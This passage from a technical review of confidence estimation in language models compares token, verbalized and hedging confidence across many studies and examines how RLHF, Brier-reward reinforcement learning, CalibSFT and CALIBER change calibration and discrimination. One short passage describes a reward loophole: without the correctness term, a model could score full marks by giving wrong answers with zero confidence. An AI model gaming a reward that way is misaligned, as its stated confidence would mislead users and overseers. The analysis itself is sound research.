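| Confidence score | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA payoff | NQ-Open AUROC | NQ-Open payoff |
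|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check, raw | 0.779 | −0.075 | 0.648 | −0.229 |
| Self-check, recalibrated | 0.779 | 0.024 | 0.648 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector, recalibrated | 0.852 | 0.042 | 0.787 | −0.012 |
| Never answering | – | 0 | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, recalibration turned a loss into a gain without changing the ranking. On NQ-Open, it reduced the loss, but never answering was still better. The selector ranked NQ-Open answers slightly better than the self-check ranked TriviaQA answers, so poor ranking alone does not explain the remaining loss. At τ = 0.65, accepting answers causes a loss if more than 35% of them are wrong, and 45.7% of the answers the selector accepted were wrong. Refitting on NQ-Open might have corrected that, but the researchers deliberately left the function unchanged.

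Strict grading may explain part of the loss. Terven and colleagues reviewed a sample of answers and found 19 on NQ-Open that exact-match grading had wrongly rejected. Correcting those labels raised the selector's payoff to −0.004, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.006.

A recalibration function fitted on a few labelled answers from a new area can be more reliable than one fitted on a different area. Afrin and Shihab asked eight small open models to state the probability that another model's answer was right, in eight areas from mathematics to summarization. They then applied recalibration functions fitted in one area to another, 448 times in all. Platt scaling made the Brier score worse than no recalibration in 34% of cases, and temperature scaling did so in 13%. Fitting temperature scaling on 16 labelled answers from the new area reduced that to 9%.

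These figures reflect small samples as well as the change. Each fit used only 24 answers from the old area, and in a fifth of the Platt fits the slope fell almost to zero. But the offset in Platt scaling also depends heavily on accuracy in the old area, which would make it more fragile than a temperature when accuracy changes.

A better Brier score did not ensure better decisions either. When the models accepted answers scoring at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other areas cut coverage from 74% to 37%. The reported penalty per question rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The size of the harm is unclear, because 0.728 is above the maximum possible at 37% coverage if an error counts as 1 and an abstention as 0.5.

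A new prompt can also make a threshold unreliable, as Kim and Kang found for token probabilities read in different contexts. A simple check after any change is to label a small batch and compare its accuracy with the average recalibrated score. Apart from sampling noise, the calibration error is at least as large as this gap. A small gap is only weak evidence of good calibration, because overconfidence at some scores can offset underconfidence at others.

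### When the number itself matters

Good ranking is not enough if nobody can adjust the threshold. A rule such as "answer only above 80%" may be part of a contract or built into software that receives scores from several models. In the experiment by Terven and colleagues, each request included the required confidence, τ, so the system needed a probability it could compare with any value of τ.

Calibration also matters when there are no labelled answers from the new setting, but Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can then guarantee it without further assumptions. For example, there could be two possible worlds in which every new answer looks the same and has the same score, but a quarter of the answers are right in one world and three quarters are right in the other. Without labels, any method must give the same probability q in both worlds, so q is at least 0.25 away from the actual fraction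 of right answers in one of them. An operator in this position has to trust the raw scores or assume that the old distortion still applies, as someone reusing a single temperature across evaluations would.

In the third case, a person reads the number. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer. The prediction that the patient will not develop cancer is probably right, so an abstention system might accept it. A radiologist would still want to know that the risk is 30%, because that could change the patient's care.

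They therefore aim for calibration among the accepted cases, meaning that a share α of the accepted cases with confidence α should turn out as predicted. If the system selects answers with the same score that it shows, calibration at each score carries over to the accepted answers, since the system accepts either all the answers with that score or none. Calibration may not carry over when the system selects with one channel and shows the confidence from another. In the running example, a system could use token confidence to select the upper ten answers and show users the verbalized confidence. Nine of those ten answers are right, but the highest confidence a user could see is 0.70. Verbalized confidence is perfectly calibrated on all twenty answers, but it is too low by at least 0.20 on average on the ten that users see.

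## Which channel separates right from wrong answers better

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared early ways of eliciting stated confidence. It reported calibration and failure prediction separately, measuring failure prediction by AUROC. Methods that read a model's probabilities separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.605 versus 0.522 in one comparison. Later studies have covered many more models but disagree about which channel is better. Much of the disagreement comes from which tokens the researchers read and how the models expressed their confidence. Whether the models reasoned before answering also matters.

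### Eighty models and judged hedging

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, evaluated 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. One prompt asked for a short explanation, an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge its answer if it was uncertain. Each response supplied three scores, so the scores apply to the same answers:

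- Number: the confidence that the model stated.
- Token: the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response.
- Hedging: a rating from 0 to 1 of how certain the response sounded. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave this rating after the researchers had removed the stated number.

Hedging is a form of verbalized confidence in which a judge turns the model's words into a number. Averaged over the models, it was roughly 10% better than the next best score on both AUROC and ECE. Across models, the ECE and AUROC of hedging were nearly uncorrelated, so the models with the best calibrated hedges were not the ones whose hedges best separated right from wrong answers. The table shows five of the models.

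| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token | ECE, number | ECE, hedging | AUROC, token | AUROC, number | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4o | 0.726 | 0.125 | 0.208 | 0.194 | 0.646 | 0.706 | 0.728 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.263 | 0.606 | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.632 | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.723 |
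| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 0.829 | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.084 | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.752 |

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, token confidence has much the best ECE and the worst AUROC.

Much of hedging's average lead comes from weak models. Mistral 7B answered only 26% of the questions correctly, and its stated numbers and token scores ranked answers no better than chance, yet its hedging score had a higher AUROC than GPT-4.1's. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out hedges. The judge tended to give such responses low confidence, and many were wrong, which inflates AUROC just as broken replies do. Among the models that answered more than three quarters of the questions correctly, the stated number had the higher AUROC at least as often as hedging did. For DeepSeek's reasoning model, the AUROC was 0.776 for the stated number and 0.741 for hedging.

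The judge may also have used its own knowledge. It saw the question, the explanation and the chosen option, and it could answer about 79% of these questions correctly. The prompt told it to rate only the certainty that the response expressed, but it may still have lowered its rating when it recognized a mistake. The study's check of the judge could not detect this because it used sentences whose truth nobody could know, such as "Laura believes it is very likely that their boss owns a blue car". The check showed that the ratings rose with the certainty expressed by the hedging word.

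The token score had a different problem. Most of the tokens in a response belong to the explanation, so the option letter hardly affects the geometric mean. If a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and the option letter's probability falls to 0.3, the mean falls only from 0.900 to 0.890. Small differences in how predictably the model words its explanation can easily outweigh that drop.

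Token confidence nevertheless ranked answers best in seven of the models, all reasoning models. Five were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and two were versions of Phi-4. This seems to contradict the results of Xi and colleagues, who found that verbalized confidence ranked Qwen3-14B's answers better than token confidence on four factual datasets. But they measured token confidence only over the final answer, whereas an average over a longer response can include the steps where the model was unsure. The datasets also differ, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

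### When researchers read only the answer

The same research group later got a different result for hedging. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, on MMLU, TruthfulQA and the reading-comprehension set SQuAD 2.0. Three small models saw only the answers, not the questions, and judged how confident each answer sounded. The table gives averages over the five tested models.

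| Dataset | Accuracy | Mean confidence, hedging | Mean confidence, token | AUROC, hedging | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.719 | 0.784 | 0.936 | 0.538 | 0.609 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.564 | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.497 | 0.647 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.493 | 0.829 | 0.704 | 0.616 | 0.624 |

Token confidence separates right from wrong answers better than hedging does on MMLU and SQuAD 2.0, while the difference on TruthfulQA is too small to matter. The average hedging score is much closer to the models' accuracy on MMLU, even though hedging separates the answers less well there.

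Two features of the design favored token confidence. First, the researchers drew 20 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and averaged the token scores over the largest group, so the token score drew on several answers while the hedging score used only one. Second, the prompt didn't ask for hedging, and on MMLU it asked for the option letter alone, so the judges had no wording to interpret. When a second prompt asked the models to hedge, the AUROC of hedging was 0.565 on MMLU, 0.521 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.627 on TruthfulQA, still below that of token confidence on MMLU and SQuAD 2.0.

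Grimbly compared token confidence with a stated confidence number in seven open models on AfriMMLU, a professional translation of MMLU questions into 16 African languages. Token confidence, measured as the probability of the option letter normalized over the options, had the higher AUROC in both English and the African languages.

| Language | AUROC, token | AUROC, verbalized | ECE, token | ECE, verbalized |
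|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.71 | about equal | about equal |
| African languages | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.429 | 0.561 |

In English, ECE gives no reason to prefer either channel, although their AUROCs differ by 0.11. The model often chose different options under the two prompts, so some of the AUROC difference may come from the answers rather than the confidence scores. In the African languages, verbalized confidence still had higher calibration error on questions where the model chose the same answer under both prompts.

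Six of Grimbly's seven models also appear, in some version, in the tables of Tao and colleagues. There, the six have an average AUROC of 0.650 for the stated number and 0.605 for token confidence, the reverse of Grimbly's English result, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the conflict. The two studies used different questions and also measured token confidence differently. Grimbly measured it on the option letter, while Tao and colleagues averaged it over the whole response. Kim and Kang showed that even the text before the answer can determine which channel separates right from wrong answers better.

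The channel that best separates right from wrong answers may still not do it well enough to be useful. Grimbly measured what share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its English error rate. Ranking answers by token confidence gave an average of 7.6%, while a perfect ranking of the same answers would have given 50.8%. Platt scaling cut the ECE in these languages from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the share of questions the model could answer practically unchanged.

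The choice of questions also affects how well any channel separates right from wrong answers. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the AUROC of token confidence fell to 0.54, below its average for the African languages. When Grimbly restricted the English set to hard questions so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, the AUROC gap between them nearly disappeared. When the comparison instead paired questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages. The data therefore cannot show whether the models' confidence is weaker in those languages or the questions are harder for them.

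### Images and translations

In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied five open models and two closed ones (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) on multiple-choice questions about images. They took the option with the highest token probability as the answer and used the model's stated probability for that option as verbalized confidence, so both channels scored the same answers.

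On MMBench, MMStar and ConBench, three general tests of image understanding, token confidence had the higher AUROC for all seven models. Ranking the channels by ECE gave a different result in eight of those 21 comparisons, including all six that involved the closed models, such as GPT-4o.

| Dataset | ECE, token | ECE, verbalized | AUROC, token | AUROC, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.913 | 0.697 |
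| MMStar | 0.284 | 0.217 | 0.740 | 0.590 |
| ConBench | 0.123 | 0.084 | 0.905 | 0.777 |

The researchers recorded a confidence of 50 whenever a reply gave no number, which may have distorted some of the results for verbalized confidence. Gaps as wide as those on MMBench probably have other causes as well.

The ranking reversed on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic disciplines. For four of the open models, verbalized confidence had AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.78, compared with 0.32 to 0.57 for token confidence. Dang and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in token confidence's AUROC to the difficulty of the questions. An AUROC of 0.32 is so far below chance that probabilities may also have been matched to the wrong options.

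In translation, neither channel is clearly better. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) used translations from English into five languages in which human annotators had marked the errors. It compared two ways of identifying the wrong tokens, using the probabilities of the models that had produced the translations, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, or asking those models how confident they were. Token probability has a particular weakness in translation, because a correct word may get a low probability when several synonyms would also be correct.

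The main measure was F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged tokens that were wrong. F1 measures performance at one threshold, which the researchers chose on separate data, and not across the whole ranking. The table compares the entropy of the token probabilities with the confidence labels the model chose for each word, which ranged from "very uncertain" to "very certain".

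| Model | F1, entropy | F1, labels | ECE, entropy | ECE, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Entropy found errors better than the labels did in Aya's translations but worse in Llama's, and it had the better ECE for both. All the F1 scores are low, although random guessing would score only 0.04 to 0.06. That baseline implies that about 95% of the tokens were correct, so giving every token a confidence of 0.95 would have produced an ECE near zero without finding any errors.

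### Correctness or willingness to commit

These comparisons don't explain why verbalized confidence is so often the worse channel for ranking answers to multiple-choice questions. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran proposes that verbalized confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

In the experiment, a model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told that another task would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or to reply "I don't know". The experiment tested four models without reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B. They answered multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions and MMLU-Pro questions on science and mathematics. Token confidence was the probability of the chosen option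 letter after temperature scaling.

Token confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. Verbalized confidence reached 0.53 to 0.65 when the models chose a phrase and 0.51 to 0.68 when they gave a number. Kumaran then measured how well the same scores predicted the decision to commit:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for committing − AUROC for correctness.

Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, the gap for phrases ranged from 0.05 to 0.26. For token confidence, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.14, with a median of 0.02.

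A positive gap does not by itself show that verbalized confidence tracks anything other than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 equally often and commits only to answers with confidence above 0.8. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71, because some answers at 0.9 are wrong and some at 0.5 are right. The gap is 0.29, even though the confidence is only an estimate of correctness.

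Kumaran compares two accounts of verbalized confidence. In the first, it is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model declines to answer when it falls below a threshold. In the second, it also contains a separate component that influences the decision to decline but is unrelated to correctness. To test them, Kumaran used token confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer, fitted a straight line to predict verbalized confidence from it, and kept the part the line didn't predict. If the first account is right, this remainder should predict neither whether the answer is correct nor whether the model declines.

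For phrases, the part of verbalized confidence that remained after removing token confidence predicted commitment with a median AUROC of 0.64, but correctness with a median of only 0.49. When verbalized confidence was removed from token confidence instead, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and commitment (0.63).

This test assumes that noise in the stated confidence does not carry over to the later decision. If the same error affects both, the part of verbalized confidence not already contained in token confidence will predict commitment even when the model is only trying to estimate correctness. The test therefore cannot easily distinguish a persistent error from a separate component. The distinction matters little for abstention, because that part of verbalized confidence was almost useless for finding wrong answers, whichever explanation is right.

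Evidence from model activations supports the idea that the decision to commit or decline forms early. Kumaran trained linear probes on the activations of Gemma 4 just after it had answered and before it saw the choice to commit or decline. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Kumaran also took a direction associated with low verbalized confidence, removed the part it shared with token confidence, and pushed the activations along what remained. This made the model decline more often, which shows that the direction can affect the decision but doesn't establish that the stated confidence itself causes it.

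Four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and a reasoning version of Qwen3 235B) showed a similar gap between commitment and correctness. For verbalized confidence, the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 0.16. But token confidence no longer predicted correctness better than verbalized confidence, which had the higher AUROC in four of the seven combinations where token confidence was available.

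Kumaran suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its reasoning, so the probabilities of the final options capture only a little of it. This fits the results of Xi and colleagues. If so, token confidence is a poor stand-in for the evidence in these models, which weakens the test of the two accounts. Verbalized confidence can then be the better available channel for a reasoning model, even if it tracks commitment more closely than correctness.

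### Combining channels

Combining two channels may rank answers better than either alone if they make different mistakes. Kumaran used both channels in a regression to predict correctness in the models that did not reason. Token confidence alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the regression explained, while the verbalized measures added a median of about 2%, so combining them with token confidence would have gained little.

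Dang and colleagues used logistic regression to build a combined score for their image models. The inputs were the two confidences, a measure of how closely they agreed, and two measures of how concentrated the option probabilities were. The researchers required every weight to be zero or more. They fitted the regression on labelled answers and tested it on others.

Combining the channels usually improved calibration, but its effect on ranking was inconsistent. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, ECE fell from 0.419 for the better calibrated channel to 0.024, but AUROC was 0.605, below the 0.704 of verbalized confidence alone. Token confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50 there, and most of the combination's inputs were token probabilities, which probably diluted the signal from verbalized confidence. On ConBench, the combination raised MiniCPM-V-2.6's AUROC from 0.702 to 0.746.

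Agreement among repeated answers is often a better signal to combine with another, and it can work well by itself. Tao and colleagues generated ten extra responses per question from each of several Qwen3 models and measured how many chose the same option as the original. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, this agreement had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.705 for hedging and about 0.69 for both the model's stated numerical confidence and token confidence.

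*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* reports that adding verbalized confidence to the agreement between just two samples raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average, or 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale used here.

One likely reason is that two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves many answers tied. Suppose the samples agree for 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, the right answer scores higher in 40% of pairs and ties in 50%. Ties count half, so agreement has an AUROC of 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. If verbalized confidence orders 70% of the tied pairs correctly, AUROC rises to 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75. Verbalized confidence can therefore improve agreement considerably even when it adds almost nothing to an option probability, which produces few ties. The gain is not guaranteed, since Meyer and colleagues' interval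 for a similar combination included zero.

A system can also use one channel to correct the wording of another. Yeh and colleagues recalibrated a confidence score, looked up hedging phrases that readers would associate with the new value, and had a model rewrite the answer with them. They then measured how well the hedges in the rewritten answers separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Dataset | Original answers | Rewritten from hedging | Rewritten from token confidence | Rewritten from sample agreement |
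|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.513 | 0.533 | 0.560 | 0.636 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.498 | 0.488 | 0.557 | 0.588 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.610 | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.664 |

Rewriting from the recalibrated hedges barely changed AUROC, as expected, because this added no new information. Rewriting from sample agreement raised AUROC on all three datasets. Hedges can therefore carry useful information about correctness, even though these models' own hedges carried little.

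### The studies side by side

The table adds three studies from earlier sections. It leaves out the studies by Tian and colleagues, who estimated answer probabilities by sampling, and by Merdjanovska and colleagues, who found that the better channel depended on the measure.

| Study | Models | Task | How token confidence was read | Which channel ranked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 80 open and closed | MMLU-Pro | Average over the whole response | Hedging on average; token in seven reasoning models |
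| Yeh and colleagues | Five open | MMLU, SQuAD 2.0, TruthfulQA | Whole answer, averaged over samples with the same meaning | Token on two datasets; nearly equal on TruthfulQA |
| Grimbly | Seven open | AfriMMLU, English and 16 African languages | Option letter | Token |
| Dang and colleagues | Five open, two closed | Questions about images | Option label | Token on three general tests; verbalized on MMMU-Pro for four open models |
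| Marashian and colleagues | Aya 23, Llama 3 70B | Finding translation errors | Probability or entropy at each token | No consistent winner, judged by F1 |
| Kumaran, without reasoning | Four open and closed | SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro | Option letter | Token |
| Kumaran, with reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 235B | Four question sets | Option probabilities during or after the reasoning | Verbalized in four of seven comparisons |
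| Kumaran and colleagues | Four open and closed | SimpleQA, multiple choice | Option number | Token |
| Kim and Kang | Five open, 7–9 billion parameters | Short answers | After the bare question, or in the prompt that produced the answer | Verbalized after the bare question; token in the producing prompt |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | Factual questions | Final answer only | Verbalized |

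## How training changes calibration and ranking

Training can change a model's calibration, its discrimination, or both, and the effects can differ between confidence channels. Preference fine-tuning changes answer probabilities although it is not designed to change confidence, while other methods reward a model for stating confidence that matches its results.

### How preference fine-tuning can sharpen or reorder scores

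RLHF usually maximizes a reward r, which predicts human approval, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best trained model gives each answer a probability of

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β).

On a question with two possible answers, training therefore shifts the log-odds by the difference between the answers' rewards, divided by β. The effect on discrimination depends on how that shift varies between questions.

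Suppose raters favor whichever answer the model already found likelier, in proportion to its log-odds. Training then multiplies all the log-odds by the same factor. With a factor of 2, confidences of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.94 and 0.84. If the scores were calibrated before, they are now overconfident, but their order and AUROC are the same. This is the kind of damage that Kadavath and colleagues' single temperature can undo. (With more than two options, sharpening can also swap some answers, just as temperature scaling can.)

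Approval also depends on things other than the model's earlier probabilities. Suppose the answer at 0.70 is a popular misconception, and raters' liking for it adds another 2 to its log-odds. The model's confidence in it rises to 0.98, above the 0.94 for the other answer. If the other answer is right, training has reversed a correctly ordered pair, and no increasing function of confidence can restore the order. Reordering can also improve discrimination, because raters who check facts will lower the log-odds of wrong answers.

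Researchers who estimate probabilities by sampling may see discrimination fall even when the order of the underlying probabilities is unchanged. If two answers have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 and each is estimated from ten samples, both estimates will be 100% about 74% of the time, producing a tie.

### Llama 2 and Qwen3 before and after post-training

Tian and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B and found that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE of the model's probabilities and the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage. Tao and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, with their base versions on MMLU-Pro. Their full results support an improvement in both ECE and AUROC only for confidence stated as a number, although they concluded that post-training improved both measures in all three of their channels.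 The table averages the six pairs.

| Channel | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | AUROC, base | AUROC, post-trained | Pairs with better ECE | Pairs with better AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.356 | 0.410 | 0.571 | 0.641 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Stated number | 0.445 | 0.397 | 0.601 | 0.658 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Hedging | 0.307 | 0.302 | 0.742 | 0.748 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Both studies found that post-training made token confidence less calibrated. Their results on discrimination seem to conflict, but they used different measures. The area that Tian and colleagues report falls when a model becomes less accurate, even if its confidence ranks answers as well as before, so their result doesn't establish that RLHF changed the ranking.

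The studies also used different models and scores. Tao and colleagues describe modern post-training as a mixture of instruction tuning and DPO, not RLHF alone. Their token score averages over a whole explanation, whereas Tian and colleagues studied short factual answers. Tao and colleagues also dropped replies that lacked a readable answer or score, 17% on average across all their models. If base models fail to follow the format more often than post-trained ones, the two versions of a model were tested on different questions.

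For the largest Qwen3 pair, token AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.733 while ECE worsened from 0.253 to 0.269. Sharpening alone would have changed AUROC very little, so either the scores changed order or the answers changed. A researcher could find out which by measuring the probability that each version of the model assigns to the same set of labeled answers.

### What a Brier reward pays for

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model answers, states a confidence c, and receives

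reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The separate z matters. Without it, a model with a chance p of being right that honestly states p would expect a reward of −p(1 − p), which is as high at p = 0 as at p = 1. It could earn full marks by giving wrong answers with zero confidence, a flaw that Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, also point out. With z included, the expected reward is p², so being right always pays.

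Averaging the reward over many answers and applying Murphy's identity gives

average reward = accuracy − calibration term + resolution − uncertainty.

At a fixed accuracy, a model can raise its reward by reducing the calibration term or increasing resolution. Suppose it answers 60% of questions correctly and always states a confidence of 0.95. The table shows what it could gain by changing only that number.

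| Stated confidence | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.95 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.3625 |
| Always 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 or 0.50, as in the verbalized channel of the running example | 0 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 or 0.30, as in its recalibrated token channel | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Stating the average accuracy every time, regardless of the question, lowers the Brier score by 0.1225. That is more than half of the total reduction available to a model as well informed as the token channel, and the rest must come from resolution. The reduction is even larger on hard questions. A model that is right 10% of the time and always states 0.90 can cut its Brier score from 0.73 to 0.09 by always stating 0.10 instead, and perfect discrimination could remove only the remaining 0.09.

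The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the best confidence for each answer is its true chance of being right. The reward therefore doesn't favor a constant confidence, but a constant is much easier to learn.

### Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward

Two groups have rerun Damani and colleagues' method on other models. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested it on held-out problems of the same kind (BigMathDigits), on TriviaQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both groups also trained a version rewarded only for correctness. All the figures are for stated confidence.

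| Model and test | ECE, before | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, Brier reward | AUROC, before | AUROC, correctness reward | AUROC, Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.344 | 0.315 | 0.145 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.824 |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 0.469 | 0.515 | 0.312 | 0.657 | 0.642 | 0.694 |
| Cohere 7B, BigMathDigits | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.753 |
| Cohere 7B, TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.763 | 0.674 | 0.814 |
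| Cohere 7B, GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.584 | 0.503 | 0.601 |

The Brier reward improved both calibration and ranking in every row, but by very different amounts. On GPQA, ECE fell by 0.27 and AUROC rose by only 0.017. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on MinervaMath, where ECE fell from 0.477 to 0.231 and AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.616. In both cases the model mostly learned to be less confident overall.

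Training with the correctness reward left the Cohere model's ECE on BigMathDigits almost unchanged but reduced its AUROC to chance. The model was right 78.9% of the time, and its ECE of 0.211 is exactly what it would get by stating a confidence of 1 for every answer. This did not happen to Qwen3-8B, so the effect depends on the model or the details of training.

### Confidence priors and how to change them

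Wang and colleagues call the distribution of a model's stated confidence before reinforcement learning its "confidence prior". As described earlier, this prior is heavily concentrated on a few high values in the reasoning models they tested. Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model actually states, so rare values get little training. For a given answer, they prove that the push toward stating a particular value is

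probability of stating it × (its expected reward − average expected reward).

Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 with probability 0.98 and 0.20 with probability 0.02. Stating 0.20 gives an expected squared error of 0.16, against 0.72 for stating 0.95. Yet the push toward 0.20 is only 0.011, about 13 times weaker than if the model stated both values equally often. Training samples eight responses per question, and there is an 85% chance that none of them states 0.20. The proof treats each answer separately, but a real model shares its parameters across questions. What it learns on one question can carry over to others, so a concentrated prior may slow learning without preventing it.

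AUROC moved in opposite directions in the training curves and the final benchmark results. During training with three reward methods, including the Brier reward, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, and AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. On the benchmarks, however, all three trained models had a higher average AUROC than the untrained one. Wang and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that training discarded questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. If the curves cover only the remaining questions, they leave out the clearest differences in difficulty, which raise AUROC on a benchmark.

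Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence of

target = ½ × share of the 50 answers that are right + ½ × z.

If 40% of the answers to a question are right, the right ones get a confidence target of 0.70 and the wrong ones 0.20. The average target for a question equals its success rate, and every right answer has a higher target than any wrong one. The researchers replace the confidence the model stated in each response with the target, then select the same number of responses for each target value. The model learns to state confidence from all of these responses, but it learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

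| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Brier reward | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

On general questions, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but made discrimination worse. CalibSFT followed by training with the Brier reward gave better calibration and discrimination than the reward alone. The AUROC gains persisted across three training runs with different random seeds. CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC for four other reward methods, though sometimes one improved much more than the other. With C3RL, for example, ECE on general questions fell from 0.480 to 0.174, while AUROC rose only from 0.622 to 0.630.

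The improvement in discrimination was large enough to matter for abstention. Wang and colleagues looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate on the mathematics problems below 10% with 95% confidence. Within that limit, the model trained with the Brier reward could answer 31% of the problems, or 63% if it was first trained with CalibSFT. A perfect ranking would have allowed 82%. Accuracy rose only from 65.3% to 67.2%, which cannot explain much of the difference.

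CalibSFT can also make calibration worse while improving discrimination. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, a model trained with DCPO had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.593. Its confidence clustered around its accuracy of 83%. Adding CalibSFT raised ECE to 0.136 and AUROC to 0.759. Someone judging by ECE alone would have rejected CalibSFT, although the new scores are much better for finding errors and recalibration could probably correct their scale.

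Wang and colleagues credit these gains to the wider range of confidence values the model tries during reinforcement learning, but their evidence for this is incomplete. When they skipped the step that selects an equal number of responses per target, the fine-tuned model used far fewer values, but its AUROC was slightly higher (0.817 against 0.799). They compared the models only before reinforcement learning, the stage where the wider range should help.

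CalibSFT also helped when stated confidence was measured more finely, by averaging over the digits the model might have written. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.836 to 0.877. This average is still a form of stated confidence, so the gain doesn't show whether training changed the token probabilities of the answers.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. A Brier reward compares the early confidence with the share of correct answers across 32 attempts at the question, because the model has not yet produced an answer. A separate Brier reward compares the final confidence with whether the model's answer is correct.

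Finlay and colleagues encountered a form of concentrated prior. When they applied all the rewards from the start, the early confidence collapsed to a few values and never recovered. They therefore trained the early confidence alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in the 7-billion-parameter model and the first 100 of 500 in a 30-billion-parameter one.

The table shows the larger model's results on BigMathDigits. CoCA-lite is a simplified version of an earlier method that elicits confidence only before reasoning. The last column is the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to each model's accuracy.

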